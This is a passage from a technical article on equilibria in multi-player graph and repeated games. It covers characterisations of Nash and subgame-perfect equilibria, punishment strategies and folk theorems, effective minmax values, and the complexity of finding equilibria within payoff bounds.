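The test is simpler in turn-based games, where a play is an equilibrium play if and only if every player gets at least their value at each visited state they own. Brice calls this folklore. Bruyère states it in *Synthesis of Nash Equilibria and Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Games* for all prefix-independent payoffs for which both sides of each zero-sum game have optimal strategies.

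We only need to check the condition at the states a player owns, because it then holds at the other states too. From a state the player does not own, the other players could follow the play until it next reaches one that the player does own, so the player's value at the first state cannot be higher than at the second. If the play never reaches one of the player's own states again, the other players could follow it forever, which would give the player exactly the payoff of the play.

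Brice and colleagues define a *requirement* as a list that gives, for each state, the least payoff that the state's owner will accept there. For Nash equilibria, this payoff is the owner's value at that state.

### Searching for a path

We still need to find a path in the secure-move graph whose averages lie within given bounds. Since early moves do not affect the averages, we can search separately in each part of the graph where every state can reach every other. In the four-state game, with all moves secure, these parts are {a, b}, {c} and {d}.

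Within one part, let f(e) be the share of time that the path spends on edge e. These shares are nonnegative and add up to 1. The path must leave each state as often as it enters it, so the shares of the state's incoming edges and those of its outgoing edges have the same sum. A player's average reward is Σ f(e) r(e), where r(e) is the player's reward on e. All these conditions are linear, so we can use a linear program to search for suitable shares.

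One set of time shares is not enough to describe a play's payoffs if the running averages never converge. Brice and colleagues give an example with two states, where staying at the first pays (0, 1), staying at the second pays (1, 0), and moving back and forth pays (2, 2). For any fixed shares of time, the two players' averages add up to at least 1. But suppose the players stay at the first state for 2 rounds, the second for 4, the first for 16, the second for 256, and so on. Each stay is so much longer than everything before it that Player 1's running average keeps falling back towards 0 at the first state, and Player 2's does the same at the second, so both players get 0 under the limit inferior.

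Ummels and Wojtczak therefore use a separate set of shares for each player, which describes the path when that player's running average is near its lowest level. Another constraint requires each player's average to be no higher under the player's own shares than under anyone else's. From any rational solution, they build a path by taking a suitable cycle for each player in turn and repeating the nth cycle n! times, so that the latest cycle always outweighs all the earlier ones. The program has one variable for each player-edge pair and can be solved in polynomial time.

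Although there are infinitely many vectors z, G(z) changes only when some zᵢ passes one of player i's state values. For each zᵢ, we therefore need to try only those values and the lower bound we want for player i, which gives at most m + 1 candidates per player in a game with m states.

### Existence when players take turns

Frank Thuijsman and T. E. S. Raghavan proved in 1997 that every turn-based game with long-run average payoffs has a pure Nash equilibrium that needs only finite memory. The characterisation gives a short proof, in which every player follows an optimal stationary strategy from their own zero-sum game against the others. This strategy guarantees the player's value from every state the play visits, so the resulting play satisfies the characterisation's condition. If a player deviates, the others switch to punishing that player.

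The equilibrium this proof produces may be poor. In the four-state game, Player 1's optimal strategy is to move straight to c, which gives both players 1, although another equilibrium gives both 2.

The players need memory to know whom to punish. Ummels and Wojtczak describe a game in which Players 1 and 2 can each deviate by sending the play to the same state, where Player 0 can punish Player 1 by going right or Player 2 by going left. If Player 0 remembers who deviated, some equilibrium gives Player 0 a payoff of 1. If Player 0's choice may depend only on the current state, one of the other two always has a reason to deviate, and no equilibrium gives Player 0 more than 0.

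When players move at the same time, there may be no equilibrium, even in randomised strategies. In one of Ummels and Wojtczak's examples, a zero-sum game, Player 1 hides or runs in each round, and Player 2 waits or throws the only snowball. Player 1 gets −1 by running when Player 2 throws, and 1 by running when Player 2 waits or by hiding when Player 2 throws. If Player 1 hides and Player 2 waits in every round, both get 0.

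Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 1 − 2ε by running with a small probability ε in each round, so any equilibrium must give Player 1 exactly 1 and Player 2 −1. If Player 1 never runs while Player 2 keeps waiting, Player 2 can wait forever and get 0. If Player 1 runs with positive probability in some round, Player 2 can throw in the first such round and hit with positive probability. Either way, Player 2 can get more than −1, so there is no equilibrium.

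### How hard it is to find a good equilibrium

Since some equilibria are much better than others, the usual task is to decide whether a game has an equilibrium whose payoffs lie within given bounds. For pure strategies, Ummels and Wojtczak proved that this problem is *NP-complete*, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. A solution consists of a stationary punishment for each player and a vector z. Karp's algorithm checks the punishments, and the linear program searches for the path.

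To prove that the problem is NP-hard, they turn logical formulas into games. Take the formula (X or Y) and (not X or Y). The game has a player for each variable and a Player 0, who visits the two clauses in turn forever and picks one term from each. All players earn 1 at every state, with two exceptions:

- Player X earns 0 at the state where Player 0 has just picked X, and likewise for Player Y.
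- When Player 0 picks "not X", Player X may end the game, after which Player 0 earns 0 forever and the others still earn 1.

If Player 0 always picks X from the first clause and "not X" from the second, Player X averages 3/4 but can get 1 by ending the game, so this is not an equilibrium play. If Player 0 always picks Y, Player Y averages only 1/2 but never has the chance to end the game, so this is an equilibrium play. In general, an equilibrium that gives Player 0 a payoff of 1 exists exactly when some assignment of true and false makes the formula true. The state values in these games are easy to find, but choosing which states to visit is hard.

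The difficulty depends on which strategies the players may use:

| Strategies | Is there an equilibrium within the bounds? |
|---|---|
| Pure and stationary | NP-complete |
| Pure | NP-complete |
| Randomised and stationary | NP-hard, but solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |
| Randomised | Undecidable |

The complexity also depends on the players' objectives. Bruyère lists the problem as solvable in polynomial time if each player wants to visit some target infinitely often, but as NP-complete for reachability and safety objectives.

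For discounted payoffs, nobody knows whether an algorithm exists that decides if some equilibrium meets given payoff bounds. Brice shows that such an algorithm would also solve the *target discounted-sum problem*, which asks whether some infinite sequence of two given numbers has a discounted sum exactly equal to a given target. In the game he uses, one player makes all the choices but always gets 0, so every strategy profile is an equilibrium, and it remains only to decide whether the other player's payoff can equal the target. Brice also gives a procedure that eventually stops if no equilibrium meets the bounds, but may run forever if one does.

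In an *energy game*, each player has a stock that rises and falls during play, and loses if that stock drops below zero. Brice proves that the problem is undecidable for these games, even with pure strategies.

### What randomisation changes

Randomised strategies can produce equilibria that the secure-move graph does not capture. Ummels and Wojtczak give a three-player example, presented here with simple numbers. Player 1 can stop the game and get 1, or pass to Player 2, who has the same choice. If both pass, Player 0 chooses between two endings, one worth 2 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2, and the other the reverse. Player 0 gets 1 from either ending and 0 if someone stops.

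If Player 0 tosses a fair coin to choose the ending, Players 1 and 2 each expect a payoff of 1 and are willing to pass. If Player 0 must choose an ending without randomizing, one of them expects 0 and stops the game. Player 0 therefore gets 1 in the equilibrium with the coin toss and 0 in every pure equilibrium.

The coin matters because the game ends after one choice. *The Complexity of Infinitely Repeated Alternating Move Games* studies players who can revise their actions forever, such as five telecommunication companies that take turns changing their prices. They can get the effect of a coin by alternating between outcomes, and every payoff vector of a randomised equilibrium is also that of a pure equilibrium.

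Finding an exact equilibrium in these alternating games is as hard as solving mean-payoff games, regardless of the number of players. With simultaneous moves, the problem is easy for two players but hard for three.

For general graphs, no algorithm can decide whether a randomised equilibrium exists within given payoff bounds. Ummels and Wojtczak prove this for turn-based games with 14 players in which only final states have nonzero rewards. Their games simulate a simple computer with two counters. Player 0 represents a counter value of n by choosing a certain move with probability 1/2ⁿ, so adding 1 halves the probability and subtracting 1 doubles it.

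For each counter, two other players check the arithmetic. Their expected payoffs always add up to 2, and either can quit and get 1. In an equilibrium, neither can expect less than 1, so both must expect exactly 1, which happens only if Player 0 has updated the probability correctly. An equilibrium that gives Player 0 at least 0 exists exactly when the computer runs forever, and no algorithm can decide this for every such computer. The payoffs from quitting are trivial to compute, but the bound they set on equilibrium payoffs has to hold exactly at infinitely many steps.

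Chance moves can cause the same trouble. Ummels and Wojtczak had shown earlier that with random transitions, the problem is undecidable even for pure strategies. Recent work looks for versions of it that remain solvable:

- *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (2025) restricts the players to stationary strategies and allows small errors, both in the equilibrium condition and in the payoff bounds. The paper proves that this version is NP-hard. It also gives an algorithm that needs only guessing, polynomial-time computation and answers to NP problems.
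- Brice replaces expected payoffs with extreme attitudes to risk. Consider a lottery that loses €100 with probability 99/100 and otherwise wins €10,000. An extreme pessimist treats it as a loss of €100 and an extreme optimist as a gain of €10,000. If all the players have such attitudes, the problem is NP-complete, and if all are optimists, a computer can solve it in polynomial time. *Finding equilibria* (2025) constructs equilibria of this kind with finite memory, which includes one memory state for punishing each player.
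- *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) studies players who move at the same time. If the others can see who deviated, they can hold that player to the minmax value with randomised stationary strategies, even though they cannot coordinate their random choices.

### When nobody knows who deviated

In a turn-based game, everyone can tell who deviated from the agreed path, because only the owner of a state chooses the move there. If several players move at once and see only the resulting state, they may know that someone deviated but not who. The state values then no longer determine which plays are equilibria.

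Bouyer and Thomasset (2019), in *Nash Equilibria in Games over Graphs Equipped with a Communication Mechanism*, give an example with five players, numbered 0 to 4. The agreed play pays 1 to each of Players 2, 3 and 4. Any one of these three can divert the play without help, and if the diversions continue forever, all three get 2. Players 0 and 1 always get 0, so they do not mind carrying out a punishment. Together, they can send the play permanently to any of three states:

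| Punishment | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Player 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Player 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Against Player 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Players 0 and 1 can therefore hold any one of the three to a payoff of 0, which is below the agreed payoff of 1. But if they cannot tell Player 2's deviations from Player 3's, any response leaves at least one of those two with a payoff of 2. That player gains by deviating, so the agreed play is not an equilibrium play.

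Whether Players 0 and 1 can identify the deviator depends on who sees whom. In one of Bouyer and Thomasset's networks, Player 0 sees what Player 4 does, and Player 4 sees what Player 3 does. Player 4 can report a deviation by Player 3 to Player 0, who tells Player 1. Nobody reports Player 2, but if the play leaves the agreed path and no report arrives, the deviator must be Player 2. The agreed play is an equilibrium play in this network. In another network, Players 0 and 1 learn only of Player 4's deviations, and the agreed play is no longer an equilibrium play.

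Bouyer and Thomasset prove that the players only need to communicate the deviator's name. Those who see the deviator report the name, and everyone else passes it on.

If the players cannot communicate, one can still find the equilibria by tracking the suspects, the players who could have caused everything observed so far by deviating alone. An earlier construction, the *suspect game*, does this with two players, Eve and Adam. At each step, Eve proposes a joint action, and Adam either accepts it or changes one player's action. Eve must use the same continuation to keep every remaining suspect from getting more than the agreed payoff, so separate punishments for each player are no longer enough.

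In a repeated game, players who cannot send messages can sometimes tell each other who deviated by playing a sequence of actions that encodes the deviator's name. Bouyer and Thomasset avoid this method on graphs because it takes time, and by the time the punishers learn the name, the play may have reached a part of the graph where they can no longer punish the deviator.

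## When punishing must itself be rational

So far the punishers have carried out every punishment, even when doing so lowered their own payoff. In the four-state game, for example, the token can go straight from a to c because Player 2 threatens to send it back to a whenever it reaches b. But if the token did reach b, Player 2 could move it to d and get 2. Sending it back would lead to c, where Player 2 gets only 1, so Player 1 has good reason to doubt the threat.

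A threat is *non-credible* if the punisher would do better not to carry it out when the time comes. Subgame-perfect equilibria contain no such threats, because their strategies must form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including one in which a player has just deviated. This leaves the punishers with fewer punishments, so the lowest payoff to which they can hold a player may be above the minmax value.

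### Punishing those who refuse to punish

The simplest credible punishment is to play an equilibrium of the one-shot game at every later stage, since no player can gain by deviating. Fudenberg and Maskin credit James Friedman with showing that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than some one-shot equilibrium does. The grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma works this way, so it is subgame-perfect if the players are patient enough.

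Colin wants Rowena to divide the money evenly, but Friedman's method can't punish her for refusing, because in the one-shot equilibrium she divides greedily and gets 100. To punish her, Colin has to cancel the division and give up the 1 he would get by acquiescing, so he needs a reason to do it.

Suppose Rowena and Colin agree that after a greedy division, Rowena will stay greedy and Colin will cancel for 13 rounds, so that both get nothing. They then return to dividing evenly. If either does anything else during the 13 rounds, the count starts again. With λ = 0.05, a greedy division is worth 100λ + 10(1−λ)¹⁴, or about 9.9, to Rowena, compared with 10 for keeping the agreement. When the punishment begins, carrying it out is worth about 5.1 to Colin. Accepting a greedy division once would earn him 1 point but delay the return to even division, leaving him with about 4.9.

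Fudenberg and Maskin prove that this method works for every two-player game. Each player holds the other to the minmax value for a fixed number of stages, and any deviation restarts the count. Patient players can sustain every feasible payoff vector that gives each player strictly more than their own minmax value, as they can in Nash equilibrium.

Aumann and Shapley, and independently Rubinstein, had used a different construction for players who do not discount. The others punish a deviator just long enough to cancel the gain. They punish anyone who refuses to take part, then anyone who refuses to punish the refuser, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin show with the following game that this can fail under discounting:

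| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

A player who plays D holds the other to the minmax value of 0 but gets −2 a stage. Suppose that both players follow a public draw at each stage, both playing C with probability 0.55 and both playing D otherwise, so that each expects 0.1 a stage. A player who plays C when the draw is D gains 1 point, and punishment takes away only 0.1 a stage, so it must last more than 10 stages to deter this. The punisher loses more than 20 points over that time. A player who refuses to punish must therefore be punished for about 240 stages, and a player who refuses to carry out that second punishment must be punished for about 5,000.

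If the players ignore any finite number of stages, these lengths don't matter. With discounting, a threatened loss of 0.1 a stage never exceeds 0.1 overall, however long it lasts, while the loss from carrying out ever longer punishments rises towards 2.1. At some level, the punisher would rather refuse. The players can avoid this problem with mutual punishment, in which both play D for a single stage after a breach and then return to the agreement. This is enough if λ is at most 1/11.

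### Three players with the same interests

With three players, there may be no way to punish everyone at once, and the lower bound on subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs can exceed the minmax value. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, a coordination game, three players each get 1 if they all choose the same number, 1 or 2, and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0, so every minmax value is 0. By the Nash folk theorem, patient players have equilibria with payoffs arbitrarily close to 0. But every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the discounted game gives each player at least 1/4, however patient the players are.

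The proof starts with a single stage, in which the players choose 1 with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. At least two of these probabilities lie on the same side of 1/2. If p₁ and p₂ are both at least 1/2, Player 3 can choose 1 and produce a match with probability p₁p₂, which is at least 1/4. If both are at most 1/2, Player 3 can choose 2 and again produce a match with probability at least 1/4. The argument is the same for the other pairs. So whatever the players do, at least one of them has a choice worth 1/4 or more.

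Now let α be the greatest lower bound on the payoffs of subgame-perfect equilibria for some fixed λ. One number is enough, because all players always get the same payoff. Take any subgame-perfect equilibrium, with payoff e. At the first stage, some player has a choice worth at least 1/4. Whatever that player does, the strategies from the second stage onwards again form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is worth at least α. The player has no profitable deviation, so

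e ≥ λ/4 + (1−λ)α.

Since e can be as close to α as we like, α must be at least λ/4 + (1−λ)α. Subtracting (1−λ)α from both sides gives λα ≥ λ/4, so α is at least 1/4. If all three toss fair coins at every stage, they get exactly 1/4, so the bound cannot be improved.

The proof needs λ > 0, since otherwise the inequality reduces to α ≥ α. Under the long-run average, Aumann and Shapley's construction gives subgame-perfect equilibria with payoffs close to 0. The long-run average is therefore a poor guide here to how very patient players who discount can behave.

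### Rewards for the punishers

In most games, players can avoid this problem by treating the punishers better than the player they punish. Fudenberg and Maskin's strategy for three or more players has three phases:

1. Everyone follows the agreement until some player j departs from it.
2. The others hold player j to the minmax value for a fixed number of stages, long enough to cancel the gain.
3. Everyone follows a new agreement forever. It gives player j less than the original one did, and gives each of the others a small bonus on top of what they would get after a breach of their own.

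If some player k departs from phase 2 or phase 3, phase 2 starts again with player k as the one to be punished.

A player who refuses to punish therefore loses the bonus. Suppose that punishing, rather than refusing, lowers a player's payoff by 2 points a stage for ten stages, and that the bonus is 0.1 a stage forever afterwards. The bonus outweighs the loss if λ is below about 0.0049. Sufficiently patient players will punish to get any bonus, however small.

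The players must be able to give bonuses to some and not to others. Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee this with a *full-dimensionality* condition, under which the set of feasible payoff vectors above the minmax values has as many dimensions as there are players. For three players, the set must be a solid region, not a surface or a line. Every payoff vector in the set is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff for sufficiently patient players. In the coordination game, all payoff vectors lie on the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), so any bonus for the punishers also goes to the punished player.

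*The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) shows that a weaker condition is enough. An equilibrium has to deter only one deviator at a time, so each player needs only to prefer every other player's punishment to their own. For example, suppose three players divide one euro by majority vote at every stage, with an equal split if no two agree. The payoffs always add up to 1, so they lie in a plane and full dimensionality fails. But the players can still respond to a breach by Player 1 with the division (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), by Player 2 with (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and by Player 3 with (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

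Such divisions are impossible if two players always want the same thing. Players i and j have *equivalent utilities* if uᵢ = c + d·uⱼ at every outcome, for some constants c and d > 0. Abreu and colleagues prove that the folk theorem holds whenever no two players have equivalent utilities. To construct the punishment agreements, they collect payoff vectors that include, for each pair of players, some that the two rank differently, and mix them using one fixed list of weights. Player i's agreement gives the largest weight to the vector that is worst for player i, the next largest to the second worst, and so on. Any other player's agreement assigns the weights in a different order, which gives player i a higher payoff.

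Another difficulty is that punishers who must randomise may prefer one of the actions in the mixture, and the other players cannot see the probabilities they use. Making later payoffs depend on the action taken solves this. Suppose λ is 0.01 and one action gives a punisher 1 point less than another. If a later bonus is worth 0.1 a stage, taking the action with the lower immediate payoff must raise the chance of getting the bonus by about 0.1. The punisher is then indifferent between the two actions and has no reason to change the probabilities.

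This adjustment depends on λ, so it is hard to make if the players do not know λ exactly. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies equilibria that are robust to the discount factor and finds that they still give a large set of payoffs when players see all past actions. The set is smaller than the usual folk theorem allows because some punishments need the punishers to randomise.

### The effective minmax value

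Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, found the right lower bound for games where some players do have equivalent utilities. Let E(i) be the set of players whose utilities are equivalent to player i's, including player i. The *effective minmax value* of player i is

min over x of max over j in E(i) of max over aⱼ of uᵢ(aⱼ, x₋ⱼ),

where x lists a mixed action for every player. The ordinary minmax value lets only player i respond to the punishment. Here, any one player in E(i) may do so, because a punisher who shares player i's interests would also gain by spoiling the punishment.

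In the coordination game, E(i) contains all three players. The single-stage step of the proof above shows that the effective minmax value is 1/4. If the players may use only pure actions, the value is 1, since two of the three always choose the same number and the third can switch to match them. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff in pure strategies is therefore 1, although the pure minmax value is 0.

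*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) states Wen's bound that, for games of any length and any discount factor, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a player less than the effective minmax value. Wen also proved the converse, that players can sustain any feasible payoffs above these values if they are patient and either can see each other's mixed actions or use only pure ones. Abreu and colleagues warn that when mixed actions are hidden, it may be impossible to give every punisher the right incentive to randomise.

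Equivalent utilities do not always raise the bound. Players 2 and 3 have the same payoffs in the matching game, where they want a match and Player 1 wants to avoid one. But if Player 1 chooses 1 while the others choose 2, neither Player 2 nor Player 3 can produce a match alone. This punishes both at once, so their effective minmax values are still 0.

The order of moves can matter too. Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, gives a game in which both players always get the same payoff:

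| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 3 | 1 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 2 | 0 |

Player 1's minmax value is 1, because Player 2 can play R. But Player 2 can always get 2 by playing L, so Player 1's effective minmax value is 2. The Nash bound on Player 2's payoff implies the same limit for Player 1, and in two-player games effective minmax values never exclude payoffs that the Nash bounds allow. If the players take turns changing their actions, the effective value rises to 3, the best payoff in the game. A player who switches to the better action is committed to it until the next turn, and the other player then gains by switching as well.

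### Requirements that the punishers must meet

On a graph, credible threats can raise the bound by different amounts at different states. A requirement q gives, for each state, the least payoff that the state's owner will accept there. A play *satisfies* q if every player gets at least q(s) at each visited state s that the player owns. If q consists of the ordinary state values, the plays that satisfy it are the Nash equilibrium plays, but the punishments that support them may give the punishers less than q requires.

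Brice and colleagues correct for this with the *negotiation function*, which recomputes each value when the punishers may use only plays that satisfy q. If player i owns state s, the new requirement is

N(q)(s) = inf over σ₋ᵢ in R(q, s) of sup over σᵢ of uᵢ(s, σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

R(q, s) contains the punishers' strategies that are rational given q. Strategies are rational in this sense if player i has a plan such that, whatever player i has done so far, following the plan against them from now on produces a play that satisfies q. If no such strategies exist, N(q)(s) is infinite.

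The same number is the value of a game between two imaginary players, Prover and Challenger. Prover tries to minimize player i's payoff, and Challenger tries to maximize it. Prover first proposes a play from s that satisfies q. Challenger either accepts it or departs from it at one of player i's states. After a departure, Prover must propose a new play from the resulting state. If Challenger keeps departing forever, player i gets the payoff of the play that these departures produce.

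In the token game on a, b and c, both players get 1 if the token reaches c. Player 1's ordinary value at a is 0, because Player 2 can keep the token at b. But Player 2's requirement at b is 1, so Prover may not propose that the token stay there. Every acceptable play that reaches b therefore goes on to c. This raises Player 1's requirement at a from 0 to 1, and another round leaves all the requirements unchanged.

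A *fixed point* is a requirement that N leaves unchanged. N never lowers a requirement, and a stricter q never produces a weaker N(q), so N has a least fixed point, q*, by Tarski's fixed-point theorem. Brice and colleagues prove that, for long-run average payoffs and pure strategies, a play results from some subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if it satisfies q*.

For one direction, take a subgame-perfect equilibrium and let q(s) be the greatest lower bound on the payoffs it gives the owner of s after histories that end at s. After every history, the equilibrium continues with a play that satisfies q, so its punishments are rational given q. Since nobody can gain by deviating, these punishments hold the owner of s to q(s) or as close to it as we like. N(q)(s) is therefore no higher than q(s), so q is a fixed point. Since q* is the least fixed point, every play that satisfies q also satisfies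 q*.

For the other direction, take a play that satisfies q*. If player i departs from it, the others switch to the harshest punishment that is rational given q*. This punishment consists of plays that also satisfy q*, so if another player departs from it, the rest can punish that player in the same way. If player i departs again and reaches a state where a harsher punishment is possible, the others switch to that one. There are finitely many states, so this can happen only finitely often, and player i never gains by it.

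Brice traces the idea to two earlier lines of work. In 2017, János Flesch and Arkadi Predtetchinski used a similar repeated calculation for games with finitely many possible payoffs. In 2019, another group used one for games in which players try to reach their targets as quickly as possible.

### A game with no subgame-perfect equilibrium

The four-state game pays (1, 1) at c, (2, 2) at d and (0, 3) for moving between a and b forever. The requirements at c and d remain 1 and 2, while those at a and b change as follows:

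| Applications of N | Player 1's requirement at a | Player 2's requirement at b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | ∞ | ∞ |

The first row contains the ordinary values. Given these values, a play from b is acceptable only if it ends at d, because ending at c gives Player 2 too little and cycling forever gives Player 1 too little. Player 1 can therefore move from a to b and count on getting 2, which raises the requirement at a to 2.

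Player 1 now refuses to go to c, which gives a payoff of only 1. Player 2 can exploit this by sending the token back to a every time it reaches b. After each return, the only acceptable proposal is that Player 1 move the token to b and Player 2 then move it to d, but Player 2 sends it back to a again. This endless cycle gives Player 2 a payoff of 3, so the requirement at b rises to 3. Since no play gives Player 1 at least 2 and Player 2 at least 3, no play is acceptable any more. Both requirements become infinite, and the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium from a or b.

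The players' reasoning is circular. If Player 1 expects Player 2 to move to d, Player 1 waits. If Player 1 always waits, Player 2 waits too and gets 3, but Player 1 gets 0 and would do better to leave for c. If Player 2 expects Player 1 to leave, though, Player 2 moves to d first.

Allowing small errors helps only if the players randomise. With pure strategies, every payoff in this game is a whole number, so a player who can gain anything can gain at least 1. Suppose instead that Player 1 moves to c with a small probability ε at every visit to a, and Player 2 always moves to d. Player 1 loses at most ε by not always waiting. Player 2 has no reason to wait, because Player 1 would eventually leave for c. These strategies form a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium.

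### Punishments that grow longer and longer

Subgame perfection can also leave the bound unchanged but make the punishments more complicated. Brice and colleagues consider a two-state game in which Player 1 controls the first state and Player 2 controls the second. Staying at the first state gives payoffs of (0, 1), staying at the second gives (1, 0), and moving between them gives (2, 2). Either player can hold the other to 1 by staying at their own state forever, so both players have a value of 1 at both states.

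Suppose the players agree to stay twice at each state before moving on, which gives both an average of 1. Player 2 could raise its average to 1.5 by never staying at the second state. Player 1 could threaten to stay at the first state forever, but this threat is not credible, because Player 1 would then get 0 and could get at least 1 by moving on.

Player 1 can instead stay only until Player 2's running average is close to 1, and then return to the agreement. No single punishment affects Player 1's long-run average, so Player 1 loses nothing by carrying it out. If Player 2 keeps deviating, each punishment brings Player 2's running average closer to 1 than the last one did. Player 2's payoff is the lowest level to which this average keeps returning, so it is at most 1, and Player 2 does not gain by deviating.

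These punishments must become longer as the game goes on. If Player 2 has averaged 1.5 over the first 1,000 stages, Player 1 must punish for 4,000 stages to bring the average down to 1.1. After a million stages, the same reduction takes 4 million. No fixed amount of memory is enough to count ever-longer punishments, so these equilibria need unlimited memory. They can give the players any feasible payoffs of at least 1 each, the same set as in Nash equilibrium.

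### Computing the least fixed point

Applying N repeatedly to find q* may never finish. Brice and colleagues describe a six-state game in which two players each start with a requirement of 1. To punish Player 1, Player 2 can move to a part of the graph where one cycle gives payoffs (1, 0) and another gives (2, 2). The first cycle is worse for Player 1, but Player 2 must also get at least the current requirement, q, and so has to spend a share q/2 of the time on the second. Player 1 then gets 1 + q/2. The game is symmetric, so both requirements rise from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2 without reaching it.

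Brice and colleagues avoid this by computing the whole function N. They replace the game between Prover and Challenger with a finite one in which Prover proposes one move at a time and the state records which vertices the token has visited since the last departure. Solving this game shows that N is piecewise affine, meaning that the space of requirements splits into finitely many regions and N is a linear function plus a constant on each. They then find the fixed points by solving linear equations and inequalities. Their algorithm was the first to decide whether a game with long-run average payoffs has a subgame-perfect equilibrium within given payoff bounds, and it takes doubly exponential time.

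Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2022), in *The Complexity of SPEs in Mean-payoff Games*, then proved that the problem is NP-complete, as it is for pure Nash equilibria. A yes answer can be checked in polynomial time using a requirement, evidence that it is a fixed point, and evidence that some play satisfies it and meets the bounds. The main difficulty was to show that all three can be short, even though the equilibrium itself may need unlimited memory. Even without bounds, deciding whether a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists is NP-hard, whereas a pure Nash equilibrium always exists in these games.

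The complexity for other payoffs varies widely. *Parity games* are win-or-lose games in which the result depends only on which states the token visits infinitely often. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026) study a broader class of games in *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*. In these games, each player ranks finitely many payoffs, and a finite automaton can recognise the plays that lead to each payoff.

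| Payoffs | Is there a subgame-perfect equilibrium within the bounds? |
|---|---|
| Long-run average | NP-complete |
| Parity | NP-complete |
| Reaching a target as quickly as possible | PSPACE-complete |
| Finitely many payoffs, recognised by automata | EXPTIME-complete |
| Discounted | Unknown whether any algorithm exists |
| Energy | Undecidable |

PSPACE problems are those solvable with polynomial memory, and EXPTIME problems are those solvable in exponential time. Bruyère and colleagues prove that their problem is EXPTIME-complete for Nash equilibria too, so subgame perfection does not make it harder. For energy games, a program that runs forever can at least list every game with a suitable Nash equilibrium. Brice leaves open whether this is also possible for subgame-perfect equilibria.

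A natural way to check a program that interacts with self-interested users is to test whether it behaves correctly in every subgame-perfect equilibrium among them. If no such equilibrium exists, even a useless program passes. *Rational Verification for Nash and Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) proposes testing the program against users who are as rational as possible, who play a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium with the smallest ε for which one exists. In the four-state game with pure strategies, this ε is 1. If Player 1 always moves to c and Player 2 always moves to d, Player 1 can gain 1 by waiting and Player 2 can gain nothing.

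## Arbitrary payoff functions: a value after every history

With discounted or long-run average payoffs, a player has one minmax value for each state, regardless of how the game reached it. Other payoffs can depend on parts of the past that the current state does not record, so the minmax value can change after every move.

For example, suppose Player 1 in the matching game wins if there is no three-way match in the first ten stages, and loses otherwise. Independent punishers can force a match with probability 1/4 at each stage, so Player 1's value at the start is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 0.056. This value rises by a third after every stage without a match, reaches 0.75 just before the tenth stage, and drops to 0 as soon as a match occurs. We could handle this game by adding the number of remaining stages to the state. In general, though, the state may need to be the whole history.

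The payoff in this section can be any bounded Borel function of the whole play. Suppose first that a player either wins or loses. A finite history can decide some conditions, such as "win the third stage". The Borel objectives are those we can build from such conditions by using "not" and by joining countably many conditions with "and" or "or". "Win infinitely many stages" is one of them, since it means that for every n, the player wins some stage after stage n. A numerical payoff is Borel if "get at least r" is a Borel objective for every number r. Borel payoffs cover practically every objective that comes up in applications.

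### Winning infinitely many stages

Suppose the players repeat the same stage game forever and player i wants to win infinitely many stages. Let d be player i's minmax probability of winning a single stage. The minmax value of the infinite game is 1 if d is positive and 0 if d is zero.

If d is positive and the players have finitely many actions, player i can keep the probability of losing the next n stages in a row at or below (1−d)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

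If d is zero and there are finitely many actions, the punishers can make it impossible for player i to win a stage, and they do so at every stage. With infinitely many actions, they may only be able to make the chance of a win as small as they like. In that case they keep it below ε/2 at the first stage, ε/4 at the second, ε/8 at the third and so on, so the probability that player i ever wins a stage is at most ε.

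Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues point out that for positive d, an objective much stricter than winning infinitely often has almost the same value. It divides the stages into blocks and requires player i to win at least once in every block. If d is 3/4, blocks of 4, 5, 5, 6 and so on stages let the player keep the chance of failure below 0.005 in the first block, 0.0025 in the second, and half the previous bound in each later one. The total chance of failure is then below 0.01, so the stricter objective has a value of at least 0.99. Failure to meet it is also detectable as soon as a block ends without a win, whereas no finite history can show that a player will fail to win infinitely often.

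### The Martin function

When players receive nothing until the end of an infinite play, the equation for discounted values loses its term for the current stage. What remains is

vᵢ(h) = inf over x₋ᵢ of sup over xᵢ of E[vᵢ(h′)],

where h′ is the history one stage later. The minmax values satisfy this equation, but so does every constant, so we cannot find the values by solving it.

A player also cannot work out how to play from the values alone. Suppose that a single player chooses 0 or 1 at every stage and wins by choosing 1 infinitely often. The value is 1 after every history, because the player can always start choosing 1 later. Choosing 0 therefore never lowers the value, but a player who always chooses 0 loses.

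Flesch and Solan deal with this by using slightly lower numbers that rise when the player makes progress. In the one-player game, a history in which the player has chosen 1 exactly k times can be given the number 1 − 0.1/2ᵏ. The number is 0.9 at the start, 0.95 after the first 1 and 0.975 after the second, and choosing 0 leaves it unchanged. A player who makes the next number as large as possible at every stage therefore always chooses 1 and wins.

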